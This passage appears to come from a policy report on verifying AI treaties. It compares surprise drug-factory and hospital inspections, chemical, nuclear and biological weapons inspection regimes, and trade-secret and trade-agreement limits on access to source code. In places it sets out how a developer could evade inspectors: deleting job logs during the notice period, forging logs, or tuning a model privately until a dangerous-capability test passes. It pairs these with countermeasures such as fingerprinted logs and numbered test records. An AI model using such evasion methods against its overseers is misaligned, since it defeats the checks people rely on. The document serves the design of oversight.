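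In March 2022, FDA began a better-designed pilot in India and China, which the trade publication Citeline described as a statistically rigorous comparison. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), FDA plans about 250 announced inspections, with at least eight weeks' notice, and about 250 unannounced ones, with 72 hours' notice or less and sometimes under an hour. By May 2024, FDA had started 142 inspections, 110 of them unannounced, and expected the final evaluation to take several more years.

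In the pilot, FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced inspection for safety, whereas most of its earlier inspections had only one. Unless the pilot's announced inspections also have two, any increase in problems found during unannounced inspections might be due to the second investigator rather than the surprise.

In May 2025, FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, without waiting to learn whether surprise makes them work better. It had still been evaluating interim results in January, according to Pharma Manufacturing. Its stated aim was to treat foreign companies like American ones, which is a reasonable argument about fairness but doesn't depend on whether unannounced inspections find more problems. Warning letters have followed. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported on one to an Indian maker of toothpaste and deodorants,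 where inspectors arrived without notice in July 2025 and found insanitary conditions and a building in poor repair. With eight weeks' notice, the company might have cleaned the site, but it would have struggled to fix the building.

The pilot has also shown the drawbacks of surprise. Two inspections in India failed because one factory had gone out of business and another was not ready for inspectors. At two other sites, investigators found a foreign regulator already there. Getting people into the country was a bigger obstacle. Investigators based in the United States may need several months to get visas and arrange travel, so staff who already live in India or China can arrive unannounced much more easily. But in June 2024, four of FDA's seven investigator posts in India and seven of its nine in China were vacant, and officials said that new Chinese laws on espionage and national security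 had slowed the pilot. An international AI inspectorate that promised to arrive within 24 hours would also need resident staff, in countries that may be even less willing to accept them.

The only randomised trial of surprise among these studies was in Danish hospitals. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with the surveyors and let it assume the inspection would fall in the two days before it. For the unannounced group, the surveyors arrived about three months early.

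Teams of one doctor and one nurse judged compliance with 113 indicators, which produced 16,202 usable measurements. Hospitals that had notice complied consistently on 96.5 per cent of them, and hospitals inspected without notice on 96.0 per cent. After adjustment the difference was 0.6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Ehlers and colleagues had expected surprise to double the share of failures, from 5 to 10 per cent. Their margin of error was about 2.5 points, so they could rule out an effect of that size.

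But the hospitals had almost no violations to hide and no reason to hide them. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed beforehand that the results would stay unpublished and have no influence on accreditation. A manager who knew the date could sensibly have ignored it, though Ehlers and colleagues could not confirm rumours that some had. In the inspection game, *L* was close to zero, and a firm that loses nothing by being caught won't spend the notice period hiding violations. The trial is good evidence that surprise adds little when the stakes are low and most of those inspected already comply. AI developers facing a ban on large training runs would have much more to lose.

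Other countries have adopted surprise hospital inspections without much better evidence. The American accreditation body, the Joint Commission, has made unannounced visits since 2006. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, a protocol for an Australian study, says the premise was that this was the "right thing to do". Ehlers and colleagues note that later research on American hospitals gave no clear picture of the effect. An early Australian pilot suggested that more organisations would fail at short notice than had failed their previous survey, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the notice from everything else that had changed. After another trial in 2017, Australia made short-notice assessment compulsory for all its hospitals. Supporters also hope that surprise will keep hospitals ready all year round, which the Danish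 trial did not measure.

### Does it matter more who inspects?

The evidence on auditors' independence is stronger. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) describes a two-year experiment in which some plants kept this arrangement. The other plants got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central pool and had a random selection of their readings rechecked.

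Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. According to Harvard Business School's summary of the study, audits were 80 per cent more likely to give a falsely favourable picture when the factory selected and paid the auditor. Honest reports also led factories with independent auditors to pollute less over time.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks at the same time, so their main comparison can't show which had the largest effect. They did not test whether announcing an audit to the plant made any difference. The repeat checks did create uncertainty for the auditor, who could not know which readings someone would take again. If the main danger is lenient inspectors, it makes sense to aim the surprise at them. An AI regulator could do this cheaply by having a second,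 randomly chosen team re-examine the same logs.

Results can also vary widely among public inspectors, who aren't paid by the factories they inspect. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024) examined the results of FDA inspectors who had made at least ten inspections in India or China since 2014. Two had found no problems in a combined 24 inspections in India, while sixteen others had found problems in all of their inspections there, more than 325 in total. Another inspector reported nothing wrong at 20 of 23 Chinese factories but found problems in almost half of his or her American inspections.

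Some of this variation may come from the factories rather than the inspectors, since FDA does not assign inspectors at random and some may have gone mostly to the worst factories. The committee suspected that inspectors differed in skill and thoroughness, and said it could not rule out bribery. If inspectors differ nearly as much as these figures suggest, a careful inspector who gives eight weeks' notice may find more than a careless one who gives none.

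Inspectors may also depend on the people they are inspecting. The FDA has generally relied on foreign factories to provide interpreters, and has no independent way of knowing whether the translation is accurate or complete. It planned a pilot in China with State Department interpreters, but in May 2024 it was still giving priority to unannounced inspections. Someone inspecting an AI developer would similarly rely on the company if they read code on its machine while an employee found the files and explained what they do. Arriving without warning does little to reduce that reliance, but bringing someone who knows the company's software would help.

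### How much does the penalty matter?

Inspections improve safety, at least in workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces went on to have 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower compensation costs, as Levine told Congress that year. The study detected no damage to employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

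Levine and colleagues compared a visit with no visit, so their result cannot show whether surprise helped. It also doesn't separate the effect of penalties, because inspectors may reduce injuries by fining an employer or by pointing out a hazard the employer hadn't noticed. It does show that inspections chosen at random can be useful without prior suspicion. The effect may be smaller for a developer hiding a training run, because it already knows what it's doing wrong and wants the run to happen, whereas an employer has its own reasons to want fewer injuries.

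FDA's experience is a better guide to what happens when punishment is awkward. It made 90 inspections in China in the 2023 fiscal year, when there were about 487 factories to inspect, so a factory's chance of a visit was at most 18 per cent. In the example with a loss of 4, that is too low to deter a violation even if every visit is a surprise. A ban from the American market could cost a factory far more than 4 times what it saves by breaking the rules, so the threat of a ban may still deter violations, but only if factories believe that FDA will carry it out.

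The House committee doubted that. In 2019, 15.9 per cent of FDA's inspections prompted by a specific concern led to a warning letter, but by 2023 only 4.4 per cent did. The committee worried that FDA was holding back in Asia for fear of causing drug shortages, though the change might also reflect which factories it inspected. The fear had some basis. One Indian plant with repeated quality failures was among only five suppliers of two chemotherapy drugs to the American market, and it stopped production in June 2023 during a shortage of cancer drugs. A government that relies on two or three AI developers for its own work would be under similar pressure to be lenient with them. Surprise inspections can raise *d*, but they don't help if the regulator is afraid to impose *L*.

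### Which findings carry over to digital records?

Even short notice leaves time to tamper with digital evidence. An engineer can delete a job log or an intermediate copy of a model in seconds, so the 24 hours' notice in MIRI's draft treaty would leave plenty of time, and searching cars at the gate would not prevent the deletion. Physical evidence can take much longer to change. A drug factory may need weeks to repair a sterile room, so 72 hours' notice gives it little help. For nuclear and chemical inspectors, who mostly look for materials and equipment, 24 hours' notice may be much less of a problem.

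However, digital records can preserve evidence that a factory floor would lose. An inspector who visits in November can't see how clean a machine was in March, but may be able to see every computing job that ran in March. Inspectors can also return to preserved logs when they have a new tip-off or better software. If one search has a 30 per cent chance of finding a violation, three searches over three years have a 66 per cent chance, provided that each later search still has a 30 per cent chance of finding what the earlier ones missed. All three will fail if the log is a good enough forgery.

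Deletion often leaves traces, too. When FDA inspected a factory owned by the Indian company Sun Pharma in November 2013, it found that workers were running unofficial "trial" tests on drug samples. According to RAPS, this practice can let a company test a sample repeatedly until it passes and only then record an official result. FDA had proof that an employee had deleted raw data from one trial, and the trial tests had tracking numbers that linked them to the official ones. RAPS also reported that inspectors at another Indian company could not establish why someone had deleted recorded events, and that the company had no procedure for keeping electronic raw data.

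AI developers could cheat on safety tests in the same way. A company could run a dangerous-capability test privately, adjust the model or the questions until the score looked acceptable, and then run the official test. Inspectors who arrived unannounced on the day of the official test would find nothing wrong. They would need a record of every test, each with a number that the company could not reuse, so that a missing test would leave a gap in the numbering.

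The sampling arithmetic carries over well to AI developers, though digital inspectors can often do better than sampling. Software can search all 200 jobs for a forbidden setting about as easily as 20, so inspectors may need a random sample only for checks that require human judgment. They would still need the list of jobs to be complete. The lesson from Gujarat also carries over, since an auditor who wants to be hired again has the same reason to be lenient about a log as about a chimney. The Danish result carries over least well, because those hospitals had no penalty to avoid.

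Regulators inspecting files rather than factories could separate the surprise from the visit. They could order a company, without warning, to stop deleting records and immediately send fingerprints of its current logs and code, then send inspectors a week later. The order would capture the records as they were, and the company would still have a week to protect unrelated secrets. This would not work if staff ignored the order and could alter the logs before taking the fingerprints, so the regulator would do better to collect fingerprints routinely, starting long before it suspected anything. Neither the order nor an inspector arriving an hour later would be enough against a government that had written false logs from the first day.

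## How have weapons inspectors combined short notice with the protection of secrets?

Chemical and nuclear plants contain military and commercial secrets too, and foreign inspectors have been visiting them at short notice for decades. These visits usually follow managed access rules, which let the inspected party shield unrelated secrets as long as it shows enough to answer the inspectors' question. Governments have agreed on such rules for chemical weapons and nuclear material, but talks that sought them for biological weapons collapsed.

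### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its member states obey the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty banning chemical weapons. Most of its inspections are routine visits to sites that governments have declared. However, the convention's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* also lets any member demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state must allow it. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the convention's annex on verification, sets the timetable for these inspections.

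| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At the start | The accusing state names the site, the suspected violation and the grounds for suspicion |
| Within 12 hours of the request | The OPCW's Executive Council may stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | The OPCW tells the accused state which site they will visit |
| Up to 12 hours after they arrive | The accused state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
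| Up to 36 hours after they arrive | It takes them to the edge of the site |
| Up to 108 hours after they arrive | It lets them in |

Even with the minimum notice, the accused state can take up to five days after learning of the inspection to let the inspectors in. It can spend most of that time negotiating over the perimeter, the boundary of the area to inspect. It may propose a different perimeter from the accuser's, but only one that encloses everything the accuser asked to see. While they wait, the inspectors photograph the exits and may search departing vehicles, though not people or their private cars. These rules make sense for drums of nerve agent but not for code, which someone could carry out on a memory stick.

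Inside the site, the accused state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to testing for certain listed chemicals. At a sensitive complex, it can ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings to enter. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspectors' report must assess how much access they got, so the other members would learn if a state had covered up half the site.

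Other rules limit what information the inspectors take away and who sees it. Nobody from the accusing or the accused state may join the team, though the accuser can send an observer if the accused state agrees. Inspectors may record only facts relevant to the accusation, and may not keep anything that turns out to be irrelevant. The accused state sees a draft of the report within 20 days and can ask the OPCW to leave out confidential information. The OPCW keeps the details and gives the other members a general account.

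The accuser doesn't need permission for an inspection. The Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, an inspection can't start until the Council approves it.

Governments practised challenge inspections before they adopted them. In June 1992, for example, Spain reported on a trial to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty. But no state has ever requested a real one. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, noted that nobody used the right in the treaty's first five years, although the United States repeatedly accused a member state of cheating. It warned that the right would lose credibility if it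 went unused. In April 2018, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes on Syria after a chemical attack at Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

One reason is that only governments can make the accusation. As FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, points out, the treaty doesn't allow the OPCW itself to demand access to a suspect site. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence*, observe that governments have not used challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. Accusers may also hesitate because they have to submit the information behind their suspicion, which might expose a spy. And if the inspectors found nothing after a five-day delay, the accused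 state could claim that they had cleared its name. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that.

An AI treaty could copy the rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. It could also bar nationals of the two countries in dispute from serving as inspectors, which neither MIRI's draft nor Whole-Lab Inspection does. The rules on managed access would work less well for AI. A chemical company can log off its computers during an inspection because most of the evidence is in its tanks and pipes, but an AI company's evidence is on its computers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual use of chips should trigger an inspection automatically, so that it doesn't depend on a government making an accusation.

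### Unannounced inspections of nuclear plants

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium to make them. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors verify them by counting, weighing and sampling. Enrichment plants raise uranium's share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. According to Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, inspectors at these plants want to detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 from low-enriched or natural uranium within a year, and the secret production of 25 kilograms in highly enriched form within a month. They either visit every month by appointment or make three to six random visits a year at short notice.

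The random visits depend on a system called the mailbox. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) explains that the operator files a record of each cylinder of uranium, often within a day of filling or disconnecting it, and can't take the record back. The operator then keeps the cylinder in an agreed place for an agreed time. If inspectors arrive during that time, they can pick cylinders from the records, weigh them and test their contents. An operator who wants to cheat therefore has to file a false record before knowing whether anyone will check it.

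A government's accounts of its nuclear material don't reveal material or activities it never declared. After its experiences in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea in the 1990s, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places. According to Durst and colleagues, inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. They can look around, measure radiation, examine records and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

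A government that wants to manage IAEA inspectors' access must say so in advance and explain what it wants to protect. If it hides so much that the inspectors can't do their job, they usually clarify the arrangements and then announce another visit, and the matter may go to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The British protocol (UK government, 2024) also refers to the IAEA's duty to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets".

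AI inspectors could easily use the mailbox system. A developer would send them a fingerprint of each day's job log, and they would arrive on a random day and ask for some of the logs to check against the fingerprints. Accounting for material would work for chips, because a company that moves 1,000 of them to a secret site has 1,000 fewer at the declared one. It wouldn't work for code or weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. Wiping surfaces for samples has no close equivalent. Uranium particles may reveal past enrichment even after an operator has cleaned up, whereas a deleted file leaves a trace only if some other record refers to it.

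### Short-notice access to uranium-enrichment halls

The closest precedent for inspecting commercially secret technology is an arrangement for centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium for power stations. A centrifuge spins a gas containing uranium to separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Each machine enriches the uranium only a little, so operators pipe many of them together into groups called cascades. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent. An operator could use the same machines to make highly enriched uranium for a bomb by rearranging the pipes to feed the output of one cascade into another.

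Inspectors who stay outside the cascade hall can check the cylinders that go in and come out, but can't rule out that the operator is making bomb material inside. Operators and governments had strong reasons to keep them out, because the design of a centrifuge's rotors, bearings and other internal parts is valuable to competitors and could help another country build a secret plant.

In 1972, an IAEA working group focused on techniques inspectors could use at an enrichment plant's perimeter, because operators would normally refuse to let them into the cascade hall. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a transcript from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that inspectors at Almelo in the Netherlands said they wanted to enter and the plant refused. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements, particularly about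 access to sensitive areas, delayed a common approach for more than a decade.

The project that resolved them began in November 1980. Its members were the six countries that had the technology (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) and the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. At first, other governments questioned American motives, and West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States about whether inspectors should look for undeclared activities at all.

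Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran their enrichment business jointly but struggled to agree on a common position on inspections. By late 1981, Walker writes, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo. The participants nevertheless agreed on specific measures without settling the argument about principle. An American contribution, *Selection of potential IAEA inspection strategies involving cascade access*, compared options with different degrees of access for a plant planned in Ohio.

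In February 1983, the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* reports that, after two and a half years of study, the members considered it the best solution for commercial centrifuge plants. They also wanted it to apply equally to every country with the technology, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. Equal treatment must have made the deal easier to accept, because no company had to reveal more than its competitors did.

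Durst and colleagues describe how a visit works:

1. The IAEA tells the national authorities that it wants to enter the cascade hall, typically within two hours. It does this 4 to 14 times a year, on dates that the country can't predict.
2. Inspectors walk through the hall, looking for equipment that could add or remove uranium without a record, and for pipes that someone has rearranged.
3. They compare what they see with photographs from earlier visits. The albums stay at the plant in a locked container under the seals of both the IAEA and the national authorities, so neither side can open it without the other noticing.
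4. They hold radiation detectors against the pipes to check for highly enriched uranium, and wipe surfaces to collect particles for analysis.

Inspectors don't look inside the centrifuges, whose casings hide the rotors and bearings. Designers can cover the displays that show the machines' speed or pressure. The IAEA's 2019 guidance suggests fixed walking routes that give a clear view of the pipes but not of the secret technology. It allows covers only where keeping inspectors out of an area wouldn't be enough to protect the secrets. It also advises companies to plan for inspectors when they design a plant, because changes are difficult and expensive once it is running.

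One of the measuring devices, a monitor permanently installed on a pipe, is particularly relevant to AI because it can give a "go/no go" answer, which shows inspectors whether highly enriched uranium is present and nothing more about the process. Durst and colleagues note that the IAEA had made only limited use of such a monitor by 2009.

The arrangement has gaps. Some countries don't allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, so a cheat can predict when inspectors won't come. The rules let inspectors take gas samples from the hall, but operators seldom allow it, and they rarely permit cameras there. If the IAEA picked its dates at random, four visits a year would give it a 29 per cent chance of entering the hall at least once in any given month, and 14 visits would give it a 70 per cent chance. A 29 per cent chance is low when the aim is to detect bomb material within a month, though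 inspectors also check the uranium that enters and leaves the plant. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Uranium Enrichment Safeguards* still listed the visits among the IAEA's methods in 2017, so operators have evidently found them tolerable for more than 30 years.

AI inspectors could follow this model quite closely when checking limits on computation, since they can mostly check the size of a training run without reading the code. The developer and the inspectors could agree on a program that searches the logs and reports only whether any job exceeded the threshold. Reference copies of the logs and code could stay on the developer's premises under joint seal, like the photograph albums. Developers could also keep their records of chip use separate from their code, so that inspectors arriving at two hours' notice would not come across anything secret.

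An essay on AI verification in the online magazine War on the Rocks argues that engineers need to "separate the compliance signal from the secret". It proposes letting the inspected party check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. But it warns that a series of individually harmless reports could together reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and calls it conjecture that such a system could work against a hostile state.

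This inspection model fails when the rule concerns the secret itself, as a ban on a training method would. Two hours' notice would also leave plenty of time to delete a log, though probably not to restore a cascade's pipes and remove every trace of uranium. The six countries were commercial competitors but not enemies, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether the United States and China could reach one.

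### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. In the 1990s, its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to those sites. The negotiations failed in 2001.

The technology made agreement difficult. War on the Rocks notes that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The facility around it may also contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention* adds that laboratories can clean up quickly. An inspector might therefore learn a lot about a company's business but very little about whether it had made a weapon.

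Drug companies had particular reason to worry about samples. The strain of microbe that produces a medicine may be a trade secret, and an inspector who took a few living cells could grow more. Supporters of the protocol replied that managed access could protect such secrets. They cited practice inspections that Britain and other governments had held at pharmaceutical and vaccine plants as evidence that visitors could learn enough without taking confidential information away. The exercises were a limited test, since the hosts had volunteered and had no weapons to hide. Drug factories already admitted government inspectors, such as those of the FDA, so the companies' objection was largely to who would be inspecting and what they might do with the information.

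In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would do little to expose cheats but would put national security and confidential business information at risk. According to War on the Rocks, disputes over export controls and biodefence (government research into protection against biological attack) were also obstacles.

The convention's members set up a new working group in 2022. By its seventh session, in December 2025, the group had only draft reports that recommended creating another group, on compliance and verification. Meanwhile, the treaty relies on voluntary annual reports. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, 113 states submitted reports, and 74 of those states restricted access to theirs.

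Model weights are more like the drug company's microbes than like uranium, because a small sample is enough to reproduce the whole product. Code is similar, and it can be used for both permitted and forbidden work. The chips themselves are bulky, expensive and hard to hide. Large AI data centres therefore fall between biotechnology and missile silos in War on the Rocks' comparison. A ban on certain kinds of AI research would have all the problems of the biological convention.

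### Who inspects, and how often?

In April 2026, researchers at a workshop organised by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre analysed 99 verification mechanisms in arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, or 95 per cent, relied on the parties' own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that 47.4 per cent of multilateral mechanisms relied on inspectors from an international organisation, but only 4.9 per cent of bilateral ones did.

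Institutional inspectors are also responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that credibility matters most when one state accuses another. It could also result from which treaties provide for accusations, and 13 cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. The data cover what treaties allow rather than what inspectors have done, so they include rights even if nobody has used them.

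Rivals inspecting each other can achieve a lot if they agree on a narrow question. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left for banned missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Because the inspectors were checking only what left the factory, they didn't need to see how it built its missiles. This would not work for an AI company, which can send out a finished model over a network.

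Chennery and colleagues would first have governments oversee AI laboratories, then build up an international inspectorate over time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead want a new international organisation that relies mainly on remote monitoring of chips and electricity, and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. They expect recruitment to be difficult because nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

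Governments also have to agree on how many inspections to allow. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, since every inspection was also an opportunity for espionage. The two countries never agreed on a number, though this was not their only dispute, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

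Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Inspectors would have a 6 per cent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test with three inspections, and a 14 per cent chance with seven. If a country needed five tests to develop a weapon, the chance that inspectors visited at least one would be 28 per cent with three inspections and 55 per cent with seven. The gap between the two offers therefore mattered more for a series of tests than for a single one. An AI developer might get what it wanted from one forbidden training run, in which case a small annual quota would be of little use unless inspectors had other evidence of where to go.

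## How does the law protect AI code, weights and training data from inspectors?

The law rarely stops a public authority from seeing an AI developer's secrets if the authority has a legal reason to look. It mostly limits what officials may do with those secrets afterwards. However, some trade agreements restrict governments' demands for source code, and the United States Constitution requires warrants for many searches and compensation for property that the government takes.

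### Why AI companies depend on trade secrecy

Copyright protects the wording of a program but not the ideas in it. An inspector who read a company's data-filtering code and later wrote a new program that filtered data in the same way would not infringe the copyright. A patent could protect the method itself, usually for 20 years, but only if the company published a description that others could follow. Trade secrecy needs no registration, has no fixed term and can cover almost any valuable information, but it doesn't stop rivals from discovering the same thing for themselves.

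AI companies often have no protection other than trade secrecy, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. Copyright probably doesn't cover weights, because they come from a mathematical process rather than a human author. The US Copyright Office denies copyright to what AI systems produce, which may leave a company without copyright in code that its own models wrote. Patents don't cover abstract ideas, such as a description of a new model architecture. Much progress also comes from better data, more computation and accumulated know-how, which nobody could define precisely enough for a patent application.

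Publication destroys a trade secret but not a copyright or patent. If an inspector posted a training method online, the company might win damages from the inspector, but rivals who read the post could generally keep using the method.

A secret keeps its legal protection when it is shared in confidence. A company tells its secrets to every engineer who needs them, and keeps its rights because the engineers have a duty not to disclose them. Six inspectors with the same duty could read the company's code without ending that protection.

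### What counts as a trade secret

Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property, requires members to protect trade secrets. Information qualifies if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 uses almost the same words. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, also from 2016, sets a similar test and lists "programs, or codes" among the information that can qualify.

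Model weights and most training code easily meet these tests if the developer keeps them private. Weights that a company publishes for anyone to download do not meet them. Training data is a harder case because much of it comes from public web pages. But TRIPS also protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of known components, so a company's choice and mixture of public documents may be a secret.

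Both trade secret laws have exceptions for governments. The American act does not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity conducted by a governmental entity" of the United States, a state or a local authority. The EU directive leaves in place any rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities "for the performance of the duties of those authorities". A regulator with the legal power to read source code therefore doesn't break either law by reading it, and a company can't refuse just by calling the code a trade secret.

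The restrictions apply once officials have the information. Under a separate American statute, federal employees who reveal trade secrets without legal authority face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. The EU directive does not change officials' existing duties of confidentiality. When drug and pesticide companies have to submit secret test data to get a product approved, TRIPS requires governments to protect that data from unfair commercial use. Governments may disclose it only if they have to protect the public or have made sure that competitors can't exploit it.

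The American exemptions don't mention international bodies. The act also protects whistleblowers who reveal a secret in confidence to report a suspected crime, but only if they tell a lawyer or a federal, state or local official. The imaginary engineer who reported her company to an international agency would have been safer going to an American regulator. MIRI's draft treaty would void her non-disclosure agreement, but Congress would probably also have to extend the federal protection to cover reports like hers.

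### What trade agreements forbid

Some governments have made foreign companies hand over proprietary technology in return for permission to do business. Technology companies asked for protection against this, and negotiators responded by adding clauses on source code to trade agreements. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief, compares several of these clauses, including those in the CPTPP and the USMCA. The CPTPP is a trade pact among Pacific countries that Britain has joined, and the USMCA covers the United States, Mexico and Canada.

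| Agreement | What each government promises | What its regulators may still do |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Not to demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition for its import, distribution, sale or use | Order changes to code so that it complies with the law; the clause provides no right to see the code |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Not to demand the source code of any software, or algorithms expressed in it, on the same conditions | Demand code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" |
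| EU–UK agreement, Article 207 | Not to demand the source code of software | Enforce competition law, among other exceptions |
| UK–Ukraine agreement, Article 132-P | Not to demand source code, including algorithms embedded in it | Demand code for an investigation, inspection or examination, through a regulator, a court or a "designated conformity assessment body" |

These clauses protect only foreign companies, so they could affect a Canadian agency's inspection of OpenAI but not an American agency's. They also apply only between governments that have signed them, and Jones and colleagues point out that the governments best known for forced disclosure have not. For example, no such clause stops China from demanding an American company's code.

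A company can't normally enforce the clauses itself. It has to persuade its own government to bring a complaint, so the clauses probably affect how laws are drafted more than how inspections are carried out. Governments can also claim a general exception for measures that protect life or public order, and trade agreements usually exempt measures that a government considers essential to its security. If the same countries later agreed to an inspection treaty, they could specify that it takes priority.

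The American wording fits a surprise inspection better than a routine review of code before release, because a visit to one company on one day is a "specific" inspection. According to Jones and colleagues, critics of the American agreements object that allowing access only case by case leaves no room for rules like the EU AI Act's, which require checks before a product goes on sale. The Pacific clause, written about a decade ago, is less helpful to inspectors. But it covers only mass-market software, so it may not protect training code, which a developer uses internally and doesn't sell.

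It isn't clear whether "source code" includes model weights or training data. None of the clauses defines it, and Jones and colleagues report that computer scientists have no settled definition either. They think someone could reasonably read the term to include training data. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result (text reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade*, 2023), and a lawyer could argue that a trained model is one. Jones and colleagues worry most that "source code" might include application programming interfaces, through which outsiders send a model questions. A government might then struggle to require even black-box tests.

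#### Do the exceptions cover auditors?

Private auditors may fall outside the exceptions for regulators. The agreement between Britain and Ukraine allows access by a "designated conformity assessment body" but doesn't define the term. Britain wants private firms to do much of its AI auditing, and Jones and colleagues can't tell whether those firms would qualify. Trade unions and consumer groups almost certainly wouldn't qualify if they wanted to examine a system before an employer or shop used it. Jones and colleagues suggest defining the exception by the task, so that it covers anyone who assesses a system on behalf of a regulator or court.

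International inspectors have a similar difficulty, because the British and American exceptions apply only to a regulator "of a Party", meaning a regulator of a country that signed the agreement. The host country's regulator could demand the code and let the international inspectors read it, but the same agreements require safeguards against unauthorised disclosure, and a company would argue that showing its code to foreigners breaches those safeguards.

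#### Did a trade deal weaken the AI Act?

Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, who co-wrote the policy brief, obtained European Commission documents about the drafting of the AI Act. The documents, which the news site Euractiv reported on in 2023, suggest that the Commission narrowed the authorities' access to source code to make the law consistent with a trade deal. Jones and colleagues go further and conclude that the EU had to reduce its ambitions.

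The documents are better evidence of officials' worries than of what the deal required, because no trade tribunal had ruled on whether wider access would breach it. Companies such as Google were also lobbying against access to source code at the time. The law the EU adopted still lets authorities demand source code in some circumstances.

#### Where do the clauses stand in 2026?

The United States had been the main promoter of these clauses, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support for them in WTO talks to keep its freedom to regulate AI and other technology. New Zealand has also stopped negotiating them, after a tribunal found that the Pacific agreement's clause didn't adequately address Māori concerns about biased algorithms. WTO negotiators left source code out of the text on electronic commerce that they settled in July 2024. Britain, the EU, Japan, Australia and Singapore still include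 the clauses in their own agreements.

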